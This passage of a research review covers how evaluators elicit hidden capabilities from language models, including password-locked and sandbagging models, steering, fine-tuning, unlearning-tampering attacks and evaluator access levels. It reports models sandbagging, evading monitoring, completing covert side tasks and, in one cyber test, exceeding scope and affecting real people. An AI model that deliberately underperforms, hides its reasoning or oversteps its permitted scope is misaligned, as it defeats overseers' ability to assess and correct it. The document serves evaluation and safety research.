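If the thresholds are right, parameter counts separate revealing from teaching less sharply than bits do. Suppose that revealing one ability takes 10 bits and teaching another takes 10,000. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, the first needs 100 to 1,000 parameters. At 1 bit per parameter, the second needs about 10,000. The second therefore takes 1,000 times as many bits as the first, but only 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

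Pre-teaching also shows that the distinction is a matter of degree. A model that had already learned half of the multiplication table would presumably need an intermediate amount of information. Finding a software flaw involves many skills, and a model might already understand the programming language but not a particular kind of bug. Fine-tuning would then reveal some of what the task requires and teach the rest, and EDL would combine both in one total. Reporting that "one example recovered half the gap, and the other half took a thousand" is more informative than labeling the capability "latent" or "new".

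### An ability that formed before the prompt worked

Earlier evidence suggests that a model can acquire an ability before ordinary prompts can elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each prompt was a list of numbers specifying colour and size. They tested whether the model could combine what it had learned to draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

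The researchers saved copies of the model throughout training and tried three ways to get the picture:

1. Give the ordinary prompt for "small" and "blue".
2. Ask for a stronger blue than usual, which they call overprompting.
3. Change the vector h that the model computes from the prompt, by adding a "blue" component and subtracting a "large" one:

h′ = h + α × h_blue − β × h_large

where α and β set the strength of each change. In five training runs, the ordinary prompt either started to work after about 8,000 training steps or never worked reliably. Overprompting and the internal change worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

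The other two methods show that the model could already combine size and colour at 6,000 steps, although it failed with the ordinary prompt. An evaluator who used only that prompt, then trained the model for another 2,000 steps and saw it succeed, would wrongly conclude that the extra training had taught it the ability. The training had mainly improved the connection between the prompt and an ability the model already had.

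Part of this advantage could come from extra attempts. Park and colleagues tried five strengths of overprompting and kept the best result, and they searched over several values of α and β. But none of these settings worked much before 6,000 steps, so repeated attempts alone couldn't produce the picture. The fact that the two methods began to work at the same time is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both affect the rest of the network through the same vector. Overprompting changes the prompt from which the vector is computed, and the internal method changes the vector directly.

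The researchers tested that route more directly with a form of patching. They took the small module that converts the prompt into h, as it was at the end of training, and put it into copies of the model from earlier in training. In some runs, the ordinary prompt then worked at about the same point in training as the other two methods, so the rest of the network could already draw the picture and lacked only a working conversion of the prompt. The swap failed in other runs, perhaps because the module and the rest of the network had changed together and the late module no longer suited the early network.

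Prompts that leave out information seem to widen the gap. In a version with circles and triangles, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

With photographs of faces, the ordinary prompt never produced a woman in a hat in 2 million training steps, but the internal change began to produce one at around 500,000. A model can therefore have an ability that the ordinary prompt doesn't elicit at any point in training. These results come from small image models, and mostly from simple shapes, so they show that such a gap is possible but not how common it is in language models.

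*The Unembedding Bottleneck* describes a similar gap in language models, at the output instead of the input. The models computed single-digit counts correctly, and a linear classifier could still recover the count from the final layer. But the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores barely responded to the directions that encoded the count. A LoRA add-on to that matrix improved counting accuracy by up to 80%.

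In both cases, a change in one place made an existing computation usable, but the faults were at opposite ends of the network. An evaluator who knew only that each repair took little training couldn't tell which end had the fault. EDL has the same limit because it measures how much the model's predictions improve, not how the model improves them. She would have to patch activations between the original and fine-tuned models to find out which components the training changed or connected.

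## Eliciting a capability that a model has been made to hide

A password-locked model hides an ability unless the prompt contains the password. Its score with the password is a known ceiling, so researchers can work out how much of the gap between its scores without and with the password another method recovers. An ordinary model has no known ceiling, so if prompting gives a score of 40% and fine-tuning gives 55%, the model's best possible score could be 55% or 95%.

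These models also let researchers compare the machinery behind different elicitation methods. A mechanism inside the model, which we can call a gate, keeps it from using an ability it has. Researchers can ask whether two elicitation methods open the same gate, and whether two ways of hiding an ability create the same one.

### Demonstrations and rewards

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password when writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs and answering MMLU questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning the locked models on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Training on solutions written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models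 above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below their full performance.

Unlocking one ability also tended to unlock others. When a single model was locked on both code and maths, fine-tuning it on demonstrations of one improved its performance on the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The different passwords may have controlled the same internal mechanism. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to give correct answers in general, which is closer to Greenblatt and colleagues' interpretation.

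Reinforcement learning was less reliable because it needs some correct attempts to reinforce. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and explaining bugs. It did worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never solved a problem.

### Why adding a vector failed

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on a version hardened with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting elicited the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering didn't. On code, only fine-tuning worked on the hardened model.

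It would be easy to conclude that steering can't reach the gate that prompts open. But Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got a very different result by changing how they steered. They took the difference between a model's average activations with and without the password, and used it as a direction v. An activation h has a coordinate h · v along this direction. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every coordinate, whereas Le and colleagues replaced the coordinate with its average value t from honest runs:

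new activation = h + (t − h · v) × v

This method, called reference-grafting, recovered an average of 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. Using random directions or adding noise to the weights recovered about 0%.

The size of the change matters because the gate has a threshold. In one Qwen model, the coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate had moved about 61% of the way, which is roughly

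−28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ +31

Most of the improvement then came within about a third of the total distance. Adding 40 to the coordinate would take it from −28 to +12, where the model would still look locked. Setting it to zero recovered only 34% of the gap on average in this model. An evaluator who tried either change could easily conclude that she had the wrong direction, when the change was just too small.

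Adding 96 should also bring an average question to +68, so the threshold shows why additive steering can fail but doesn't show that it must. The choice of layers also affects the result. Le and colleagues used a search to pick five layers. In Llama 3 8B, editing those five recovered 100% of the gap, editing five random layers recovered 74%, and editing all the layers they considered recovered only 45%, probably because so many edits disrupted other processing.

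Reference-grafting also worked on two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, recovering 99% and 94% of the gap, but it recovered only 44% on a Gemma model. On code, it recovered 92–105% in three models that specialise in programming and 39% in a general-purpose model. Steering's earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the kind of steering used.

However, the method needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which Le and colleagues got by using the password. Two pairs of honest and locked runs were enough to recover 97% of the gap, but estimating the direction without the password recovered only about 28%. Reference-grafting is therefore much better for studying a known locking mechanism than for eliciting a capability hidden by an unknown one.

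### Different gates for different kinds of suppression

Le and colleagues also prompted some models to answer incorrectly, and used reinforcement learning to train others to do so whenever the prompt contained signs of an evaluation. Reference-grafting worked on the models trained with reinforcement learning too, with recoveries of 95–101% in three model families. The same operation could therefore reverse suppression from instructions, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

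But the direction needed was different each time. The directions for prompted and fine-tuned suppression had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.13, ignoring sign. For reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.17 to 0.26, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

As earlier sections showed, vectors can look different and still have the same effect, so the transfer tests are more informative:

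| Where the direction came from | Where the researchers used it | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | Another subject, same fine-tuned model | 91–98% |
| One fine-tuned model | Another, separately trained model | 48–76% |
| Prompted suppression | Fine-tuned suppression | About 0% |
| Fine-tuned suppression | Prompted suppression | Low and variable |

The first row gives averages for four sizes of Qwen model. A direction from school science questions unlocked hidden knowledge about hazardous biology, so it evidently represents whether the model is holding back knowledge, regardless of subject. The second row is a baseline for the last two, since it measures how much transfer is lost when two models are trained separately with the same method of suppression. The loss between prompted and fine-tuned suppression is much larger, so the method itself must matter. Le and colleagues didn't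 report a transfer test for reinforcement learning, so the evidence that it has its own gate is weaker.

Even if the gates differ, the model may work out its answers the same way once they are open. The grafted value is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. The rest of the network has to produce them, just as it does when a function vector makes a model name capitals. One gate might depend on an instruction to fail and another on a missing password, while both control access to the same look-up. In the terms of the first section, the gates affect which task the model selects or whether it uses the result, and they could differ while task execution stays the same.

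The high recovery rates don't prove that execution is the same, because two separate look-ups could get similar scores, and Le and colleagues' transfer tests concern only the gates. To test execution, researchers could unlock both models, find the heads that matter for answering in one, and ablate those heads in the other. If the same questions then went wrong in both, that would be good evidence of shared execution.

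### When the suppression takes effect

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), a companion study by the same three researchers, examines where in the network the gate operates. It proposes that early layers write a signal to underperform along one direction in the residual stream, and that a later layer reads this signal and selects an answer, which the model then stores in other dimensions.

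If this is right, a single edit has to come between the two steps. If the edit is too early, later layers can write the signal again. If it is too late, the wrong answer has already formed, and removing the signal won't change it. In one Llama model, layer 15 wrote the signal most strongly, and the answer began to form around layer 22. A single edit at any layer from 11 to 19 recovered at least 70% of the gap. The rule is only approximate, since this range includes layers before the strongest write.

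Across three models and the same three kinds of suppression, 28 of 33 runs had a layer where one edit recovered at least 70% of the gap. The median recovery was 96%. One of the failures was a Qwen model locked by reinforcement learning. Its answer began to form around layer 24, while the signal was still being written at layer 26. A single edit recovered 44% of the gap in this model, and editing every layer in the tested range recovered 95%.

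These results suggest that the gate usually acts before the model settles on its answer. They don't show whether a locked model works out the correct answer and then avoids it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does when the suppression is prompted. When told to sandbag, Llama 3 8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. A model can answer like this without working out which option is right. If it does, opening the gate would make the model compute the answer rather than reveal one it had already computed.

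### A lock that resists fixed edits

Without the password, the hardened model changes its activations across a whole band of layers instead of mainly along one direction, so there is no good place to make a single edit. Tan and colleagues found that the median recovery from one edit was between 1% and 5%, depending on the model.

More flexible edits did no better. Le and colleagues fitted a map that turned the hardened model's locked activations into close approximations of its unlocked ones. The map also reproduced the coordinate that had controlled the original gate, but it recovered almost none of the ability. They attribute this to later layers disrupting the activations again after each edit. The hardened model still has the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original model's.

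Tan and colleagues fully recovered the capability by another method. They ran the model on the password, saved the information that its attention heads would normally read from those tokens, and supplied it while the model answered questions without the password. This has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt, so full recovery follows mathematically and isn't evidence of a new way to reach the capability. More surprisingly, a password with the wrong digits worked about as well as the right one, and so did an unrelated word in the same format. Removing the marks around the password reduced recovery to 60–70%. The gate therefore responded to the password's general form, which may help explain why Hofstätter and colleagues could sometimes open such gates with prompts.

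In the hardened model, measured recovery also depends heavily on the scoring method. On the version that Hofstätter and colleagues released, reference-grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared only the scores for the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was only 35% when they counted only coherent answers. The ordinary password-locked models from the same release still wrote coherent text. An evaluator who looked only at the answer letters would think that the edit had restored the capability in both kinds of model, when in the hardened model it had mostly made the correct letter score highest.

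On a hardened model that Le and colleagues built themselves, reference-grafting made performance slightly worse (a recovery of −11%). Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although Hofstätter and colleagues had found it the most dependable method. So how well a method works can vary between models hardened with the same general technique.

### Networks of attention heads

All the edits above act on the residual stream. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked instead at how attention heads vary together. They ran four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on the same 400 MMLU questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to fail. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads were related across the questions, and treated the strongest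 25% of these relationships as connections in a network.

They then sorted the heads into groups with dense internal connections. When the models sandbagged, connections within the groups became less common in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. The drops were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all possible connections. Rewording the honest instruction changed the figure by at most 0.24 points, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the drops.

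The weaker connections might be an effect of sandbagging rather than a cause. If a model chooses an answer mainly by its position instead of working through the question, the heads that normally process the question might vary together less. Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal relationship between the network and sandbagging.

They did, however, ablate the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more accuracy than ablating random heads, including random sets matched for layer or number of connections, and reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. These heads therefore contribute to prompted suppression, whether or not the network analysis explains how.

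The same approach recovered much less of the capability when training had suppressed it. When Llama 3.3 70B was told to sandbag and given five demonstrations, ablating the selected heads raised its MMLU accuracy from 20% to 47%. In two password-locked Mistral models, also given five demonstrations, ablation raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. This fits the idea that prompts and training create different gates, but differences between the models could also explain the gap.

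The study also compared several elicitation methods on those two models and their hardened versions. "Prefill" means writing the start of the model's answer for it, and the last column is a method that trains small adjustments to the selected heads:

| Model | Prefill | Five demonstrations | Full fine-tuning | Adjusting selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 28.2% | 52.3% |
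| Password-locked, post-trained | 50.3% | 51.4% | 17.8% | 51.6% |
| Hardened, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Hardened, post-trained | 25.4% | 28.1% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

In the base models, demonstrations did about 30 points better than fine-tuning on the password-locked version and about 30 points worse on the hardened one. The two methods can't depend on exactly the same thing, or they would have succeeded and failed together. Fine-tuning results on the password-locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be all noise.

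The poor fine-tuning results on password-locked models are hard to reconcile with the 2024 results. The answer format may be one reason, since Greenblatt and colleagues also needed hundreds of examples when the answer was a single letter. The training setup may be another, since a small adjustment to selected heads did far better than full fine-tuning, so training could clearly recover the ability.

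### A blinded test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators who didn't know. One team prepared five models. Two were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model unless they received a password, and the other three were benign. The team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the evaluators.

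A second team first used prompts, transcripts and classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception, and it classified one of the five models correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it got two right. These scores understate how good the tests were, because the team ran out of time to train on every task. Analysis after the game showed that fine-tuning on one correct solution to the relevant task would have elicited the hidden ability from both sandbagging models.

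The two models differed in how far unlocking spread. One sandbagged on many tasks, and training it on a single science solution raised its score on a hacking test by 17 points. The other sandbagged only on the hacking test, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its score. So unlocking doesn't always spread as it did for Greenblatt and colleagues. If training on a neighbouring task doesn't unlock an ability, that may only mean that whatever hides the ability is specific to a few tasks.

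Training also improved some benign models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One benign model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. The selective sandbagger gained about 35 points on the hacking test, although the password raised its score by only 13 points, so training must have done more than undo the suppression. In tic-tac-toe, most models scored almost perfectly after one demonstration. The opponent always responded the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

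Two other results suggest that gates differ. Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests brought refusals close to zero but didn't improve their scores, so refusal and sandbagging seem to have been separate in these models. Adding noise to the weights worked much better against prompted sandbagging than against the trained kind. With the best amount of noise, prompted models typically about doubled their scores, while the trained models improved by an average of 9% on tasks where they sandbagged and 4% on tasks where they didn't.

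### Sandbagging that nobody trained in

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to a model that starts sandbagging without being told or trained to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did this in controlled settings, but none of the experiments covered here used such a model. In the experiments above, each kind of suppression had its own direction, so a direction from a password-locked model probably wouldn't restore a capability suppressed in some other way. An evaluator may also have no runs without sandbagging to use in finding the right direction.

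The suppression of a capability might not lie along a single direction. When Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model sandbag in free text instead of in a single answer letter, the suppression was spread over many tokens. In three of four successfully trained versions, no edit recovered the ability without damaging the text.

Fine-tuning may be more widely useful, but password-locked models are probably an easy test for it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that these models can rely on a simple rule about the password, while natural suppression might depend on the context in more complicated ways. Their models had also been trained to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models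 locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

A model that sandbags strategically could also undermine the training meant to stop it. Taylor and colleagues describe how a model could fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no good attempts to reward. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests a partial remedy on models trained to sandbag. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions first stops the model from failing consistently, and reinforcement learning then improves its answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that this recovers 88–99% of full performance, even with a very weak supervisor. But the method fails if the model can tell training from deployment, because it can perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards.

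Natural sandbagging could be easier to detect in one respect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model without that training might have to work out when and how to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal this. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Because the model was acting under instruction, this doesn't show that it sandbags on its own, but Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes an OpenAI researcher who worries that it already does so on safety-related tasks.

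## Combining methods in a dangerous-capability evaluation

One success is stronger evidence than many failures. If a model finds an exploitable flaw in real software with one prompt out of ten, the nine failed prompts don't matter much, because an attacker can use the one that worked. The evaluator only has to check that the model didn't copy a published solution or make a lucky guess and, if she fine-tuned it, that the training didn't teach it the skill. Excess description length can help with the last check.

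Ten failures are harder to interpret. They are strong evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the methods could have failed separately.

### How much are three failures worth?

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of three elicitation methods would miss it 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

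0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose a common cause, such as the model recognising the test, makes all three fail together 10% of the time. Each method still misses 20% of the time overall, so its chance q of failing for another reason in the remaining 90% of cases must satisfy

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2

which gives q ≈ 0.111. The chance that all three miss is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10.1%

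That is more than twelve times as high, even though each method is as good as before. Adding more methods with the same weakness cannot bring the figure below 10%.

Suppose the evaluator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the capability and assumes that no method can succeed without it. One failure lowers her estimate to 17%. Three independent failures would lower it to 0.8%, but three failures with the common cause would lower it only to 9%.

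She would do better to replace one of the three methods with one that the common cause doesn't affect, even if the new method is less reliable. If the new method also misses 20% of the time, the chance that all three miss falls to 2.2%. If it misses half the time, the chance is still only 5.6%.

To estimate the common cause, she can try pairs of methods on models whose abilities she knows, such as password-locked models. If each method misses a share m of the known abilities and both miss a share J, then under the same assumptions

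common cause = (J − m²) / (1 − 2m + J)

Suppose each method misses 10 of 50 abilities, including 6 that both miss. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 2. The miss rate m is 0.2 and the joint miss rate J is 0.12, so the common cause has about an 11% chance of making both methods miss an ability. An estimate from 50 cases is rough, and the common cause could be different in a model that hides an ability for some other reason.

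Elicitation methods can all fail because a question is hard, even if they don't share a circuit. These failures can look like evidence of shared machinery, and they hide the capability just as well as failures caused by a shared circuit do.

### Which methods might fail together

The pairings below are inferences from how the methods work and from results on mostly small models. They aren't measured failure rates.

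| Methods | Possible common cause | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and demonstrations | The model refuses, or recognises a test | Use a version trained not to refuse, or fine-tune |
| Demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning on the same examples | The examples are weak or misleading | Get examples from another source, or use reinforcement learning |
| Steering and the prompts that supplied the vector | The prompts never made the model select the task | Train the vector directly |
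| Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts | The model never produces a correct attempt | Fine-tune on a few solutions first |
| Any methods with the same tools and scoring | A tool breaks, or the scorer rejects valid answers | Read the transcripts, and have a person try the task |

Instructions and demonstrations share more attention heads than chance would predict, but far from all, so their failures probably overlap only in part. The failures of prompting and fine-tuning seem to overlap less, since each method did far better than the other on some of the models that hid a capability.

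Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could affect every method in the table. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model. Readouts of the model's activations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% can't be used as the probability of a common cause, because the audits tested behaviour rather than capability and, as cheema complains, Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed what the model did.

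An evaluator could use steering to investigate whether evaluation awareness is lowering scores. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, and she could do the same during a capability test. If the score rises, evaluation awareness was probably lowering scores across several methods. If it doesn't, the steering may have suppressed only part of those representations, or it may also have damaged the capability being tested.

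### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model's best score is a lower bound on what it can do. More prompting can raise that bound, but nobody can try every prompt. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² different prompts that are only 20 tokens long.

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a related limit for systems that choose between two actions. Suppose an evaluator tests m situations and assumes nothing about the others. The smallest average error she can guarantee, when she predicts how likely the system is to take each action, is

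error = ½ × share of use outside the m most common situations

If the 100 most common situations make up 60% of use, 100 tests can guarantee that the error is at most 20 percentage points. If no situation recurs exactly, no finite number of tests can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. An upper bound on capability therefore needs an assumption about untested cases.

One possible assumption is that changing a model's internals brings out at least as much capability as any prompt would. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to designing a building for several times its intended load. They tested the assumption on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning, which here means training meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. Of these, 64 were snapshots, eight from each of eight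 unlearning methods, and the other was a public release.

The researchers tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. The tampering included perturbing activations, removing weights, and fine-tuning on either biology papers or harmless text. Each prompt or perturbation had to work for every question, so it couldn't simply force one particular answer. These are accuracies on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and the best snapshot from four of the unlearning methods:

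| Unlearning method | Before elicitation | Best prompt-based method | Best tampering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between removing the knowledge and keeping the model useful. Prompts recovered 5% of the gap between the rerouted model's score and the original model's 70%, while tampering recovered 91%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tamper attack resistance held up better, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent.

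The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best of five prompt-based ones on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a proprietary prompt-based attack from AISI, which the team defending the models couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly reliable, but not guaranteed, upper bound on what prompts could elicit. The same score is only a lower bound on what someone who can fine-tune the model could elicit, because a better training set-up might recover more.

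Teaching is probably not the main reason for this success, although the fine-tuning data included biology papers and may have taught the model something. A single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods, and 64 short extracts can't teach much of a field. The tampering methods also needed fewer passes through the model than the leading automated prompt searches.

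Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in which methods worked on which models. Three factors explained 89% of the variation across all 11 methods, and the researchers infer that the methods exploit related mechanisms. But if unlearning was more thorough in some models than in others, every method would do worse on those models, whether or not the methods shared machinery. The result is also harder to interpret because snapshots from the same unlearning method resemble each other, and methods with larger effects counted for more in the analysis. The main factor separated fine-tuning on biology from all the other methods, which fits the view that fine-tuning can succeed or fail independently of prompting.

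Using several types of method also improved predictions. With four predictors, the correlation between the predicted and actual success of the worst prompt attack was 0.77 when all the predictors were prompt-based and 0.83 when some involved tampering. All the unlearning models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so these figures may not carry over to larger models. *TamperBench* (2026) has since provided a standard set of tampering attacks and defences. It measures general ability as well as harmful answers, so an evaluator can see when an attack has simply broken the model.

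### What an upper bound has to cover

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two ways to estimate an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be. "Human-bounding elicitation" estimates how dangerous people could make the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or adding tools. "Generalization-bounding elicitation" estimates how dangerous the model could become if something in deployment unlocks behaviour that the tests didn't.

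For the human question, the evaluator can compare her testers with the people they stand in for. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who could do more work and would probably be more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The comparison goes out of date as elicitation techniques improve. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests, but a company that has released the weights can't recall them.

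A larger team of testers doesn't establish how a model will perform in deployment. If the model sandbags only when it recognises a test, 100 testers might all see the same poor performance. One of two approaches Redwood describes is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. This can work when the cause of underperformance also shows up during the helpful-only training. A general aversion to harmful tasks probably would show up, so training would tend to remove it, but sandbagging on a handful of important tasks might go undetected and remain.

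The developer would then need other evidence against targeted sandbagging, such as evidence that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones in the usual way. The first of these arguments has weakened since Redwood made it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected.

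The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. For this to give an upper bound, three things have to hold:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming lowers its reward or raises its loss during training.
3. Training then removes the underperformance.

When a task set is small, training can miss the tasks on which a model sandbags. Redwood imagines splitting ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. A model might also distinguish human-written demonstrations from its own text. It could then imitate the demonstrations well during training and still sandbag when it writes an answer itself. One remedy is to mix human-written and model-written passages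 irregularly, so that the model can't predict which comes next.

The training signal fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. AI agents also succeed with strategies that people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to imitate the experts could make it worse. Reinforcement learning avoids imitation, but a model can make it fail by never trying the good strategies. A person could counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

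Even a good signal may not remove the problem if there are few examples, or if the model sandbags so rarely that its average loss hardly changes. Redwood therefore recommends testing the whole procedure on models trained to underperform. Success on several different kinds of hidden ability would be reassuring, but a model could still have abilities that no known method brings out.

### Running the tests

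Redwood's argument suggests basing the amount of elicitation effort on the people in the threat scenario. AISI matches its elicitation to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors. A test of what a lone beginner could do might use ordinary prompts and public tools. A test of what a well-funded group could do with stolen weights should also include fine-tuning.

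AISI's protocol asks researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. It also asks them to check for leaks between training and test data, and to report methods that didn't help so colleagues don't waste time on them. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A comparison between two models can therefore be badly wrong if one received much more elicitation than the other.

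The evaluator should develop her methods on practice tasks and keep the final test tasks separate. Liu's analysis suggests varying the model's tools as well as its reasoning time, because a new tool can give the system information and actions that more reasoning can't.

How the evaluator should handle a failed task depends on why the model failed. Refusals, cut-off instructions and crashed tools are faults in the test set-up more than limits of the model, so she can fix them and rerun the task, even in the final test. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, she should try to fix that on the practice tasks, but count any such failure in the final test. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another, so she needs to check on the practice tasks whether they carry over. For example, making the model check every step may prevent mistakes but use up its budget before it finishes.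 Guidelines for evaluators recommended this approach in 2024.

Some results should make an evaluator doubt the test itself. If six runs of one task score 1, 8, 0, 9, 2 and 7 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or a tool may be unreliable. The test may also be faulty if the model fails easy tasks as often as hard ones. A second team should try to beat a low score before the evaluator accepts it.

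Repeated runs measure chance variation more than the quality of the method. If a model fails 40 independent attempts, its true success rate with that method could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. All 40 failures could also be due to the same bad prompt.

### What outside evaluators can do

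An evaluator outside the company may not have access to methods that fail separately. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including written reasoning | Minimal |
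| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as activations or token probabilities | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive |

Instructions and demonstrations need only black-box access. Steering needs access to activations, and fine-tuning is part of white-box access. With AL1, every method goes through the prompt, so they could all fail if the model refuses or detects that it is being tested. A helpful-only version would remove some of that risk without exposing the model's internals.

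The choice of methods also depends on how much time evaluators have. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. A few days may be enough to try many prompts, but not to build training sets and check what fine-tuning taught the model. Lack of time also hampered the evaluators in the blinded sandbagging test.

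The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. Under their interpretation, a company could meet the "best practice" standard without letting evaluators fine-tune or steer its model.

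Companies have reasons to limit access, since an evaluator could leak details of the design or use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and logs of what evaluators do. A restricted interface could let an evaluator run fine-tuning jobs or read activations without having a copy of the weights.

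Stronger elicitation also makes containment more important, because an evaluator who removes a model's refusals removes something that might have stopped it from doing harm during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

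### What Anthropic's system cards report

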